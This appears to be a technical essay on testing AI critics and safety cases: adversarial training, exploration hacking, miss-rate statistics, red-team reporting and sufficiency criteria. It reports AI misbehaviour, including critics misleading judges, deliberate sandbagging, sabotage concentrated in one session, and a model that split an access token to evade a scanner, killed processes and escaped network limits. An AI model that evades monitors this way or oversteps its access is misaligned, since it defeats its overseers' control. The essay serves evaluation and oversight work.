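So far the critic has stayed fixed while the policy changed. Training both together might stop the policy from settling on the critic's weaknesses. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, tried this with short biographies and computer programs. For each biography, the critic named one fact that was likely to be wrong, and an external *validator* checked it against Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic earned 1 and the policy 0. If it was right, the policy earned 1 and the critic 0. In symbols, training looks for

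max over policies of the min over critics of E[R(x, y, c)]

where x is the task, y is the output, c is the point that the critic picks, and R is 1 if the output is right on that point. An output is fully correct only if its weakest point is correct, so a perfect critic would need to check just one point.

Online training raised the share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. The share first dipped to 64.1% because the critic hadn't yet learned which facts to challenge. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

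Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether its training mattered. In the programming experiment, the critic proposed tests that the policy's code might fail. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The critic that kept learning stayed above 39%, even though the policy it was testing was improving faster. The effect on the finished programs was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic (one more problem solved) and to 93.3% with the learning critic (three more).

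The results on biographies were more mixed. With a smaller model, training with the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than training with the learning critic (82.5% against 81.7%), partly because the policy wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while training with the learning critic raised the average to 21.6. But the biographies from training with the frozen critic also averaged fewer wrong facts, 3.8 instead of 4.8, so a reader who cares more about errors than omissions might still prefer them.

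The validator mattered more than the choice of critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, just below the untrained model's 61.9%. The critic only chooses what to check, so all the outside information about whether the policy is right comes from the validator. Random verdicts are an extreme case and don't show how accurate a validator has to be. In the programming experiment, joint training still helped even though the validator relied on a dataset with faulty and incomplete tests. For the biography results, the same tool served as the validator and the final measure, so the scores would not have revealed it if the policy had learned to exploit that tool's errors.

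In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind trained a policy and a critic without a validator. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from an AI model's feedback.) The policy solved competition mathematics problems, the critic attacked each solution, and a language model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. When they trained the policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best from training on the true answers.

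The critic also learned to mislead the judge with capital letters and claims that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that this limit may also have excluded valid objections.

Joint training can also fail to produce honest play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied the form of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their safety case. One model breaks an answer into claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information, even though the rules rewarded honesty in theory.

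A company that trains both the critic and the agent should save every version of each and test the versions against one another. If this week's critic misses faults in last month's agent that last month's critic caught, it has lost the ability to detect them, and the agent may learn them again. A planted-fault trial has to run long enough for this to happen. People should also check the validator regularly by hand, because both models are being trained on its mistakes.

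### What if the policy never tries the better action?

All of these loops depend on the policy sometimes trying the better action, and the exploration hacking described earlier would prevent that. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* explains that a model could hack exploration by giving some high-scoring actions a very low probability.

GRPO trains a policy by comparing the rewards for a group of attempts at the same task, so the reward provides no training signal when every attempt earns the same. If the policy tries the better action once in 1,000 attempts and each group has eight attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain that action.

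Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built test models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way. Monitors could detect these models, as could adding random noise to their parameters, and fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the hidden abilities. The researchers had trained the models to underperform, so the experiment shows that such resistance is possible, but not that models develop it on their own. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* argues that training could easily stop deliberate underperformance in some domains but is very unlikely to do so in others.

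For debate and similar setups, Buhl and colleagues propose freezing the policy and training its opponent further. If the policy's reward barely falls, the policy was probably playing about as well as it could. If the reward drops, say from 0.80 to 0.60, the policy had weaknesses that training should have exposed earlier, and either side may have been holding back. A small drop is less reassuring when the two sides are copies of one model, because the opponent may avoid the same strategies as the policy.

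The company can also compare the agent with the best of many attempts by a trusted model, as it can with the red team. It has to pick the best attempt with a trusted check instead of the critic, because the critic's score would favor some attempts that merely fool the critic. An honest agent would then look as if it were holding back, and the company might train it until it learned to fool the critic too.

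Neither method distinguishes an agent that deliberately avoids an action from one that has never come across it. In either case, the company can start by adding examples of the better action to the training data, so that the loop no longer relies on the agent to find it.

### When the damage comes before the correction

Online training can't make up for a decision whose consequences are unacceptable and irreversible. If the agent deletes a customer's only copy of a database, the critic may reject the deletion within a second, and that night's training may make another deletion less likely, but the data are gone. The loop would also have no example of a rare fault before the first accident. At the invented company, a fault that occurs once in ten million decisions would come up about every three years.

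Christiano's argument also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since either would stop the correction. He warns that even when every decision is small, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of steps that people don't understand. For example, a coding agent might remove one rarely used safety check in each of 1,000 edits. If the critic judges each edit separately and approves it, retraining more often won't help.

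A low average error rate doesn't prevent errors from clustering either. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research agent that would need a minimum number of bad actions to sabotage a project, and they argue that its error rate wouldn't allow that many in one session. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and a session has 1,000 actions. At a 1% error rate, a session averages ten bad actions, and 50 would be extremely unlikely if they occurred at random. But a 1% average over 100 sessions allows 1,000 bad actions, so the agent could behave perfectly in 99 sessions and spend the other one entirely on sabotage. The company therefore needs evidence about the worst session as well as the average. Buhl and colleagues would also reset the agent's environment after each session so that bad actions couldn't build up across sessions.

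The company can reduce ρ by keeping backups, delaying deletions for a week and requiring human approval for irreversible actions. Because ρ multiplies both terms of the bound, halving it halves the bound, even if the critic doesn't improve. For higher stakes, Buhl and colleagues suggest reviewing many candidate actions before the agent carries any out. They think this might keep the error rate steady, but they don't expect it to be enough by itself when a few errors could cause a catastrophe.

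## How many cases and how few errors are enough?

Suppose the critic catches all 300 bad actions in the final test set. Its true miss rate is probably not zero, because a critic that misses one bad action in 500 would catch all 300 more than half the time. The company can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### From misses to an upper limit

If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the critic catches one bad action with probability 1 − p and all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

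(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A handy shortcut for clean results is 3/n, where n is the number of cases.

When the critic misses some cases, the exact binomial method (also called Clopper–Pearson) finds the value of p at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance. For two misses, that means adding the chances of zero, one and two:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850 × p² × (1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

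The 44,850 is the number of different pairs among 300 cases. A computer solves the equation by trial and gets about 2.1%.

| Misses | Upper limit with 300 bad cases | Bad cases needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0% | 299 |
| **1** | 1.6% | 473 |
| **2** | 2.1% | 628 |
| **5** | 3.5% | 1,049 |
| **15** | 7.6% | About 2,300 |

A limit of 1% means that a critic with a true rate of 1% or more would do this well at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 clean cases shift the odds by a factor of ten towards a failure rate of 0.5% and away from one of 1%. But 520 clean cases shift the odds towards 0.05% and away from 0.1% by a factor of only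 1.3. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

A test that requires a perfect score can also reject good critics. A critic with a true miss rate of 0.25% has only a 47% chance of catching all 299 cases, but a 95% chance of missing no more than five of 1,049. Both results support the same 1% upper limit on the miss rate, so the larger test is less likely to reject a good critic.

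The limit applies to the test set's whole mix of bad actions. If only 15 of the 300 are edited tests and the critic catches them all, its miss rate on edited tests could still be as high as 18%. A company that worries about edited tests in particular needs about 300 of them.

### Cases that repeat one another

Inserted flaws often share a template. An engineer might write one way of disabling a test and apply it in ten repositories, and a critic that recognises the first will probably recognise the other nine. The effective number of cases follows from the formula used earlier for panels of judges, with k as the number of cases in each group and ρ as the correlation between results within a group:

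effective cases = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If 300 cases come in groups of ten, each group from one template, and the correlation within groups is 0.5, the effective number of cases is 300/5.5, or about 55. A test with no errors then gives an upper limit of about 5.3% on the error rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent cases. Ten more cases from each template would bring the total to 600 but raise the effective number only to 57, so the company should write new templates instead.

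Grouping related questions makes results less precise in real tests too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined results from Anthropic's models on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the standard error was 1.9 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between results on versions of the same problem, and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

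A result with no errors can't be used to estimate the correlation between cases from the same template, because every case has the same score. The company can estimate it from the results of an earlier critic that made more mistakes. More cautiously, it can count each template as one case, which leaves 30 cases and an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Mislabelled cases shift the estimate itself, and a larger test set doesn't help. If the company knows how often its labels are wrong, it can reverse the formula given earlier:

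true miss rate = (measured miss rate − e × (1 − f)) / (1 − e)

Here e is the share of "bad" labels that are wrong and f is the critic's false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, a measured miss rate of 9.5%, with e and f both at 5%, gives the true miss rate of 5%. The result is sensitive to e. It would be 6.9% if e were 3%, and 3.1% if e were 7%.

The same reasoning applies when a model's verdicts serve as labels for the agent's everyday work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. In the terms used here, with m as the model's miss rate, it is

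true share of bad actions = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

The critic in the first table flagged 115 of 2,000 actions, or 5.75%. Its false-alarm rate was 5% and its miss rate was 20%, so the corrected share of bad actions is (5.75% − 5%) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or 1%. The raw figure is nearly six times this corrected share, which matches the 20 bad actions that experts found.

In practice, m and f are estimated from a limited number of human labels, and Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the company had measured f on 700 acceptable actions and m on 300 bad ones, the interval around the 1% estimate would run from zero to roughly 3.5%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about f, so the next human labels should go to acceptable actions.

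Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when the correction can make an estimate worse. The formula divides by 1 − m − f, which is close to zero for a weak judge, so small errors in m and f become large errors in the result. The correction can also fail when it reuses error rates measured on another model's outputs. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions, and both judges he tried were much better at grading one model than the other. When the same error rates were used for both models, the correction favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

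A retrained agent can cause the same problem. Suppose the agent learns a fault that the critic usually misses, so the share of bad actions rises to 3% and the critic's overall miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. The critic now flags 6.05% of actions. A company that still uses the old error rates would estimate that 1.4% of actions are bad, less than half the true share.

### What the rates mean in a day's work

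Suppose the agent has improved until only 0.1% of its 10,000 daily actions are bad, and the critic now reviews every action before it runs. That leaves ten bad actions a day. A critic with a 10% miss rate lets through one a day on average, or 365 a year. At a miss rate of 1%, one gets through every ten days. Halving the number of bad actions the agent attempts would reduce the number that get through by as much as halving the miss rate.

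With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the critic also rejects about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable actions. Together with the nine bad actions it catches, that makes 109 alarms a day, and the share that are real is

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of twelve alarms are false, so an engineer who checks them may start approving the flagged actions without looking, as users of Claude Code did with permission requests. The share of false alarms depends on how often the agent acts badly as well as on the critic. If 1% of the agent's actions were bad, nearly half of the same critic's alarms would be correct.

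At the lower rate, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.09%. The company's test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the critic passed all 700 acceptable actions, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 0.43%, or 43 false alarms a day.

### Sampling rare bad actions

When one action in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 4,000 contains about four bad ones. The company can find more by dividing the month's 300,000 actions into groups, or strata, and labelling a larger share of the groups where bad actions are likely. Each labelled action then gets a weight equal to the number of actions it represents:

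| Group | Actions | Labelled | Weight | Bad actions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected by the critic** | 3,270 | 545 | 6 | 45 | 270 |
| **Passed, but of a risky kind** | 15,000 | 2,500 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| **All other passes** | 281,730 | 1,000 | 282 | 0 | 0 |

The risky kinds of action might be uploads, deletions and edits to tests. With 4,045 labels, the company finds 49 bad actions instead of four. The estimated miss rate is 24 out of 294, or 8.2%. The unweighted rate, 4 out of 49, is the same only because the first two groups have equal weights.

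The last row is the weak point. Labeling a thousand actions and finding none bad is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which in a group this large would be about 840 bad actions. With that many, the critic's true miss rate would be 76%. To lower the upper limit to 30 bad actions, the company would have to label about 28,000 actions from this group and still find none bad. It can't skip the group, because any new kind of fault that nobody thought of as risky would be there.

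### A few human labels and many model labels

A slower model could label every action in the last row, and people could use a random sample to correct it. One method, called PPI++ (an extension of prediction-powered inference), starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average on all actions − model average on the human-labelled actions)

Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find that 1.2% are bad. The model flags 6.3% of those actions but 5.8% of all the month's actions. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more suspicious work than the month as a whole, so the method lowers the 1.2% estimate a little. Most of the model's flags may be wrong, but because the sample was random, the errors affect both flag rates equally on average and cancel out.

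The number λ sets how much weight the model gets. For a model as inaccurate as the first table's critic, the best value is about 0.14, which reduces 1.2% to 1.13% and saves only about 10% of the human labels. Setting λ to 1, as the original version of the method does, would make the estimate about five times as variable as one based on the human labels alone. With a model that had a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, each human label would be as useful as about five labels without the model.

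Lee and colleagues found a similar limit for their own correction. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat averaging the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Fiedler found PPI++ more stable than the older correction when judges were weak. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this type become biased when the share of bad cases in the human-labelled set differs from the share in the work being measured. Both are right, so the choice depends on how the company picked its cases. PPI++ suits a fresh random sample of the current agent's actions. The older correction can use a held-out set in which 30% of the actions are bad, if the judge's error rates are the same there as in ordinary work.

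### Testing again and again

A 95% limit allows a 5% chance of a false pass each time the company uses it. If a critic is just below the required standard and the company tests it every week on fresh cases, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 weeks. Adding cases one at a time and stopping at the first good result also raises the chance of a false pass, as does testing many versions and choosing the one that scores best.

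Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method that allows a tester to look after every case. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the company wants to show that the critic misses fewer than 2% of bad actions. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the miss rate is 2% or more:

- Each time the critic catches a fresh bad action, the company multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
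- Each time the critic misses one, the company multiplies the stake by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.

These multipliers compare a critic that misses 0.5% of bad actions with one that misses 2%. If the true miss rate is 2% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the company can stop and declare a pass as soon as the stake reaches 20. In general, the stake has to reach 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false pass. Statisticians call a stake with this property an *e-process*.

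A critic that makes no mistakes needs 198 catches to pass, or 149 if the company fixes the test's size in advance. Each miss raises the requirement by about 91 catches. *CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with a method that chooses the most informative cases to label, using model scores that the tester fixes beforehand.

Each new version of the critic has to start again with a stake of 1. If the company expects to test ten versions and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any bad one, it can limit that chance to 0.5% for each version. The stake must then reach 200, which takes 349 catches without a miss.

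The agent changes too, and catches from May still count toward the stake even if the agent learns to evade the critic in June. The company should therefore run a second bet, that the critic has become worse. For example, it could multiply this bet's stake by 4 after each miss and by 0.94 after each catch, and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20. Three misses in the first 20 cases would trigger the alarm. But a long run of catches would shrink the stake almost to zero, and the company would then notice a decline far too late. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by dividing the starting money among bets that begin at different times. This made their tests more sensitive when the bets also adapted to the failure rate seen so far.

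### Reporting the results of an adversarial search

None of these limits turns red-teaming results into a miss rate. They require the tester to draw cases from the work in question at random, or with known probabilities, whereas a red team keeps a case because the critic fails on it. Betting doesn't solve this problem. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a search for hard cases can't estimate average performance, however carefully the tester decides when to stop.

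Such a search can test a different claim, that no sizeable group of cases falls below a standard. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human labels 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. A search that learned from each label concentrated on the weak categories, and it needed fewer labels than most searches planned in advance to show that the system fell short of the 83% standard.

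Passing an audit of this kind is weaker evidence than failing it. In simulations, systems with a real weakness often passed when the search was poor. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a valid test can't return a pass with any useful reliability before the search has used its planned budget.

Published *attack success rates*, the share of attacks that succeed, have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such a rate estimates something only if the tester has defined the population of attacks, the conditions and what counts as success. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts succeeds at least once in 63% of sets of 100 attempts. Both figures describe the same attack, so comparing one critic's 1% with another's 63% would be meaningless.

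The company can limit the estimated chance that a whole search finds a severe fault by treating each search as one case. Suppose it runs the same red-team procedure 20 times from independent starting points, with the same budget, and no run finds a severe fault. The chance that another such run would find one is then at most 14%, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to a different procedure.

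How much reassurance a failed search provides depends on how often the search would succeed against unsafe and safe systems. In one of Kaur's examples, a search succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9/0.1, or nine. If the search instead succeeds 85% of the time against a safe system, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how reassuring a failure is. The planted-fault test described earlier estimates how often the company's search succeeds against a critic with known weaknesses.

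Software testers face the same question when an automated search finds no bugs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose testing program could help certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme proposes using the Good–Turing method to estimate what remains undiscovered. In an example from *STADS* (2018), the estimated chance that the next test input would reveal new program behaviour fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

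The method can also estimate how many more kinds of fault further searching would find. Suppose a finished red-team model makes 10,000 attempts and finds 30 kinds of fault, six of them once and four twice. The formulas Böhme gives suggest that at least four or five kinds remain within this search's reach, and that another 10,000 attempts would find about three of them. The company can compare that gain with the cost of the extra attempts.

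For two critics that faced fresh searches with the same budget, a report might look like this:

| | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| **Computing time** | 800 GPU-hours | 800 GPU-hours |
| **Planted faults found** | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| **Verified kinds of fault** | 30 | 12 |
| **Kinds found per 100 GPU-hours** | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| **Severe kinds** | 6 | 5 |
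| **Computing time before the first severe find** | 15 GPU-hours | 200 GPU-hours |

The red team did about equally well on planted faults, so a weaker search probably doesn't explain the new critic's lower total. Finding a first severe fault now takes about 13 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), which is an improvement if the agent's training explores less than that. But almost all the faults that disappeared were minor, and five severe ones remain.

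## When may a developer rely on the review system?

Comparing two critics shows which is better, but even the better one may not be good enough. To decide whether it is, the company has to connect its test results to the harm it wants to prevent. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

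A safety case starts from a *claim* about the system, such as "the critic misses fewer than 10% of bad actions", and usually divides it into smaller claims. *Evidence*, such as a test result or a proof, supports the smallest claims, and the developer has to explain why it does. A *defeater* is a possible fact that would undermine the case, such as the critic having trained on some of the test cases. The developer has to look for defeaters and show that each one is false or harmless.

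### The four claims in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues sketched such a case for their AI research agent, which works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and after perhaps 12 hours it sends back a paper. They train the agent by the form of debate described earlier, in which a second model estimates how likely each of the agent's claims is to be true. A simulated human judge settles the last disputed claim. The debates continue in deployment, and the developers use the results to train the agent further.

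To show that this agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome, its developers would have to defend four claims. The company with the coding agent could test its own version of each:

| Claim | Tests of the coding agent that could support it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Training has converged** | Trial runs that continue until both the reward and the trusted check level off | Whether the agent avoided a better strategy |
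| **The converged system rarely errs** | Fresh held-out cases and a fresh red-team search | Errors that the trusted labels share |
| **The error rate doesn't drift in deployment** | Monthly random samples and planted-fault trials | Damage between one sample and the next |
| **The setting tolerates that error rate** | Attempts to cause a serious loss, in a sealed environment, with a limited number of bad actions | Routes to harm that nobody tried |

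A level reward curve shows that training has settled, but not whether the result is close to the best possible play. Buhl and colleagues need it to be close, so they have to rule out exploration hacking, which they can't yet do. They also assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle in the wrong place, but they call this mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank.

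The claim about errors is the hardest to test, because the sketch is meant for work that people can't mark. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but impractical procedure in which simulated human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. They would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that those answers are mostly true. Debate could give different answers if a model won with an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. They hope that their form of debate prevents this, but it works only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the outcome. They have no evidence for that condition either.

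The ideal procedure also depends on human judges who don't share biases. Researchers could measure shared biases in mathematics, where they know the right answers, but the results might not apply to other subjects. For now, engineers can determine the right label for most of the coding agent's actions, so the company can measure the review system's error rate directly.

Online training supports the claim about drift, because the agent keeps training on the same reward. The developer still has to show that retraining happens often enough, that it reaches every copy of the agent, and that the agent can't switch it off.

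For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent saves every remaining error for a coordinated plan. They then rely on the earlier argument that sabotage requires more bad actions than fit into one session. A held-out set can't show how many actions sabotage requires, since that depends on what the agent has access to. The argument could still fail if online training makes the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. It could also fail if the agent misleads people with statements that are all true, or coordinates with copies of itself in other sessions.

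The argument requires all four claims to be true. If a company were 90% sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only about 66% sure of all four. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They suggest combining it with independent kinds of evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave.

### What safety engineers object to

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries but left out much of the method behind it. The paper says that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the lack of crashes during testing is only a small part of the argument. Many AI safety cases, by contrast, consist mainly of pre-release tests that found nothing wrong.

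This objection applies to a company that relies only on its final test set. The record should also show why the developers chose this reward, which faults they found during development and how many versions failed. As the earlier example of the list of training ideas showed, a pass after four failures can mean far less than a pass on the first attempt. The debate sketch is less open to the objection because it covers both training and deployment, though it takes the pre-trained model as given.

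Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. They discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases harms their thinking. They reply that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence of risk from the start of development. That would help, but people who have to argue that a system is safe will still tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues rely mostly on the practice of other industries and don't test whether their approach would have prevented a failure in AI.

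Some risk always remains, and in established safety practice a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept this *residual risk* or spend more to reduce it. British regulators expect companies to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So even if a company's critic passes its test, the company should fix a known fault if the fix is cheap.

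Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because each case should fit its own system and change along with it. But a developer that can change its pass mark after seeing the results could pass any system. To prevent this while keeping the case adaptable, the developer can fix its pass marks before each decision and review them between decisions, using a running list of the hazards it has found.

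### A sufficiency criterion for the coding agent

Developers' rules often state a goal without saying how to measure it. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system with what it calls High capability. Someone has to define "sufficiently" in measurable terms before a system can fail this requirement. A *sufficiency criterion* is a measurable condition, fixed before testing, that the critic and the loop must meet before anyone relies on them.

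Suppose the company wants to let the coding agent act without asking a person first. The critic will check every action before it runs, and nightly training will continue to use 2,000 of its verdicts. The agent attempts about ten bad actions a day.

The company first decides that it can accept losing $250,000 a year, with $200,000 for ordinary mistakes and $50,000 for one severe mistake. Ordinary mistakes cost about $500 each to repair, so about 400 can get through each year. If the agent attempts ten a day, that allows a miss rate of about 11%, which the company rounds down to 10%. It sets a limit of 5% for severe actions, such as publishing a customer's files. At that rate, the agent can attempt at most 20 severe actions a year if no more than one is to get through on average.

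| Condition | Pass mark | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest single loss** | No action open to the agent can cost more than $50,000 | Remove the permission, or have a person approve the action |
| **Attempted bad actions** | At most ten a day, and at most 20 severe ones a year, including those the critic stops | Roll back to the last version that passed |
| **Misses in ordinary work** | At most 21 among 300 fresh bad actions, and none among 60 of each severe kind | People go on approving risky actions |
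| **False alarms** | At most two among 700 fresh acceptable actions | Give the critic more context or retrain it |
| **Red-team search** | No severe fault in ten independent searches of 120,000 attempts each, using a method that finds 19 of 20 planted faults | Repair the critic and search again from new starting points |
| **Trial runs** | In ten runs of 120,000 scored actions, the trusted check ends no lower than it began, and the critic's pass rate stays within five points of it | Don't train on this critic's verdicts |
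| **Recovery** | Each of five planted faults falls below 1 in 100 within 150 attempts and stays there for a month | Review more actions of that kind, or retrain more often |

Meeting the marks for misses and false alarms puts the 95% upper limits on their rates at about 10% and 0.9%. The recovery mark counts attempts rather than days because the loss depends on how many bad actions occur. If the critic stops nine in ten, about 15 of the 150 attempts get through and cost the company $7,500.

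Finding 300 bad actions takes the most work. At ten a day, that is every bad action from a month, so the company has to search the actions the critic passed as well as those it rejected. With only 100 bad actions, it could keep the 10% limit only by allowing at most four misses.

The agent has to meet every condition, because a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, a critic that misses 2% of today's bad actions can still ruin the agent in a trial run. A pass should also expire. Here it might last a month, or less if the company gives the agent new tools or replaces the critic. In a month, the agent trains on about half as many actions as in each trial run.

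The custodian of the held-out sets reports the results, but someone else should decide whether the developer may rely on the review system. That person, the risk owner, could be the executive whose budget covers the losses, and the head of security could veto a pass. The team that built the critic can present its case but has no vote.

### Who can say no?

In September 2026 OpenAI published initial rules for such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the rules cover only this stage of training,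 not deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety rules for AI training. Under these rules, an employee outside the work writes a dissent, looking for holes in the safety case and separately estimating the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for halting every affected run if a new finding, such as a security hole, invalidates the case.

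The written dissent is a good safeguard against safety that exists only on paper, because it makes somebody responsible for finding what is wrong. But the people with vetoes all work for the company that loses money when a run stops. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards across the industry. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

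In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the rules but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of arguments that list known risks one by one, presumably because the list may omit the risk that matters. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when something prevents it. The criterion for the coding agent likewise counts severe actions that the critic stops, because a critic with a 5% miss rate will eventually let one through.

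Developers also need a default for when they can't tell whether an alert is real. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Requiring staff to prove that an alarm is false causes more unnecessary pauses than requiring them to prove danger, but under the second rule they could easily run out of time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that the September pause, which followed a model's escape from its network restrictions, lasted 11 days.

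### Why a repaired critic needs fresh cases

Suppose the critic misses 30 of the 300 bad actions and fails. The company adds those 30 to its training data, and the retrained critic catches all 300. This shows only that the critic can learn 30 cases. The old test set has become training data, so the company needs 300 new bad actions, a new red-team search and new trial runs. If it plans to allow a second attempt, it also has to split the 5% chance of a false pass between the two attempts, which lowers the maximum number of misses allowed for a pass from 21 to 19.

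OpenAI faced a similar question with a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that the tests before deployment had not caught. In one case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running so that the scanner never processed the whole token, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

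OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine, and the severity looks low partly because the command timed out.

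The replay showed that the repair worked on known failures. OpenAI got better evidence when it then restored only limited access, kept monitoring and saw no serious circumvention for several weeks. That evidence still depends on the monitor detecting any circumvention that occurs.

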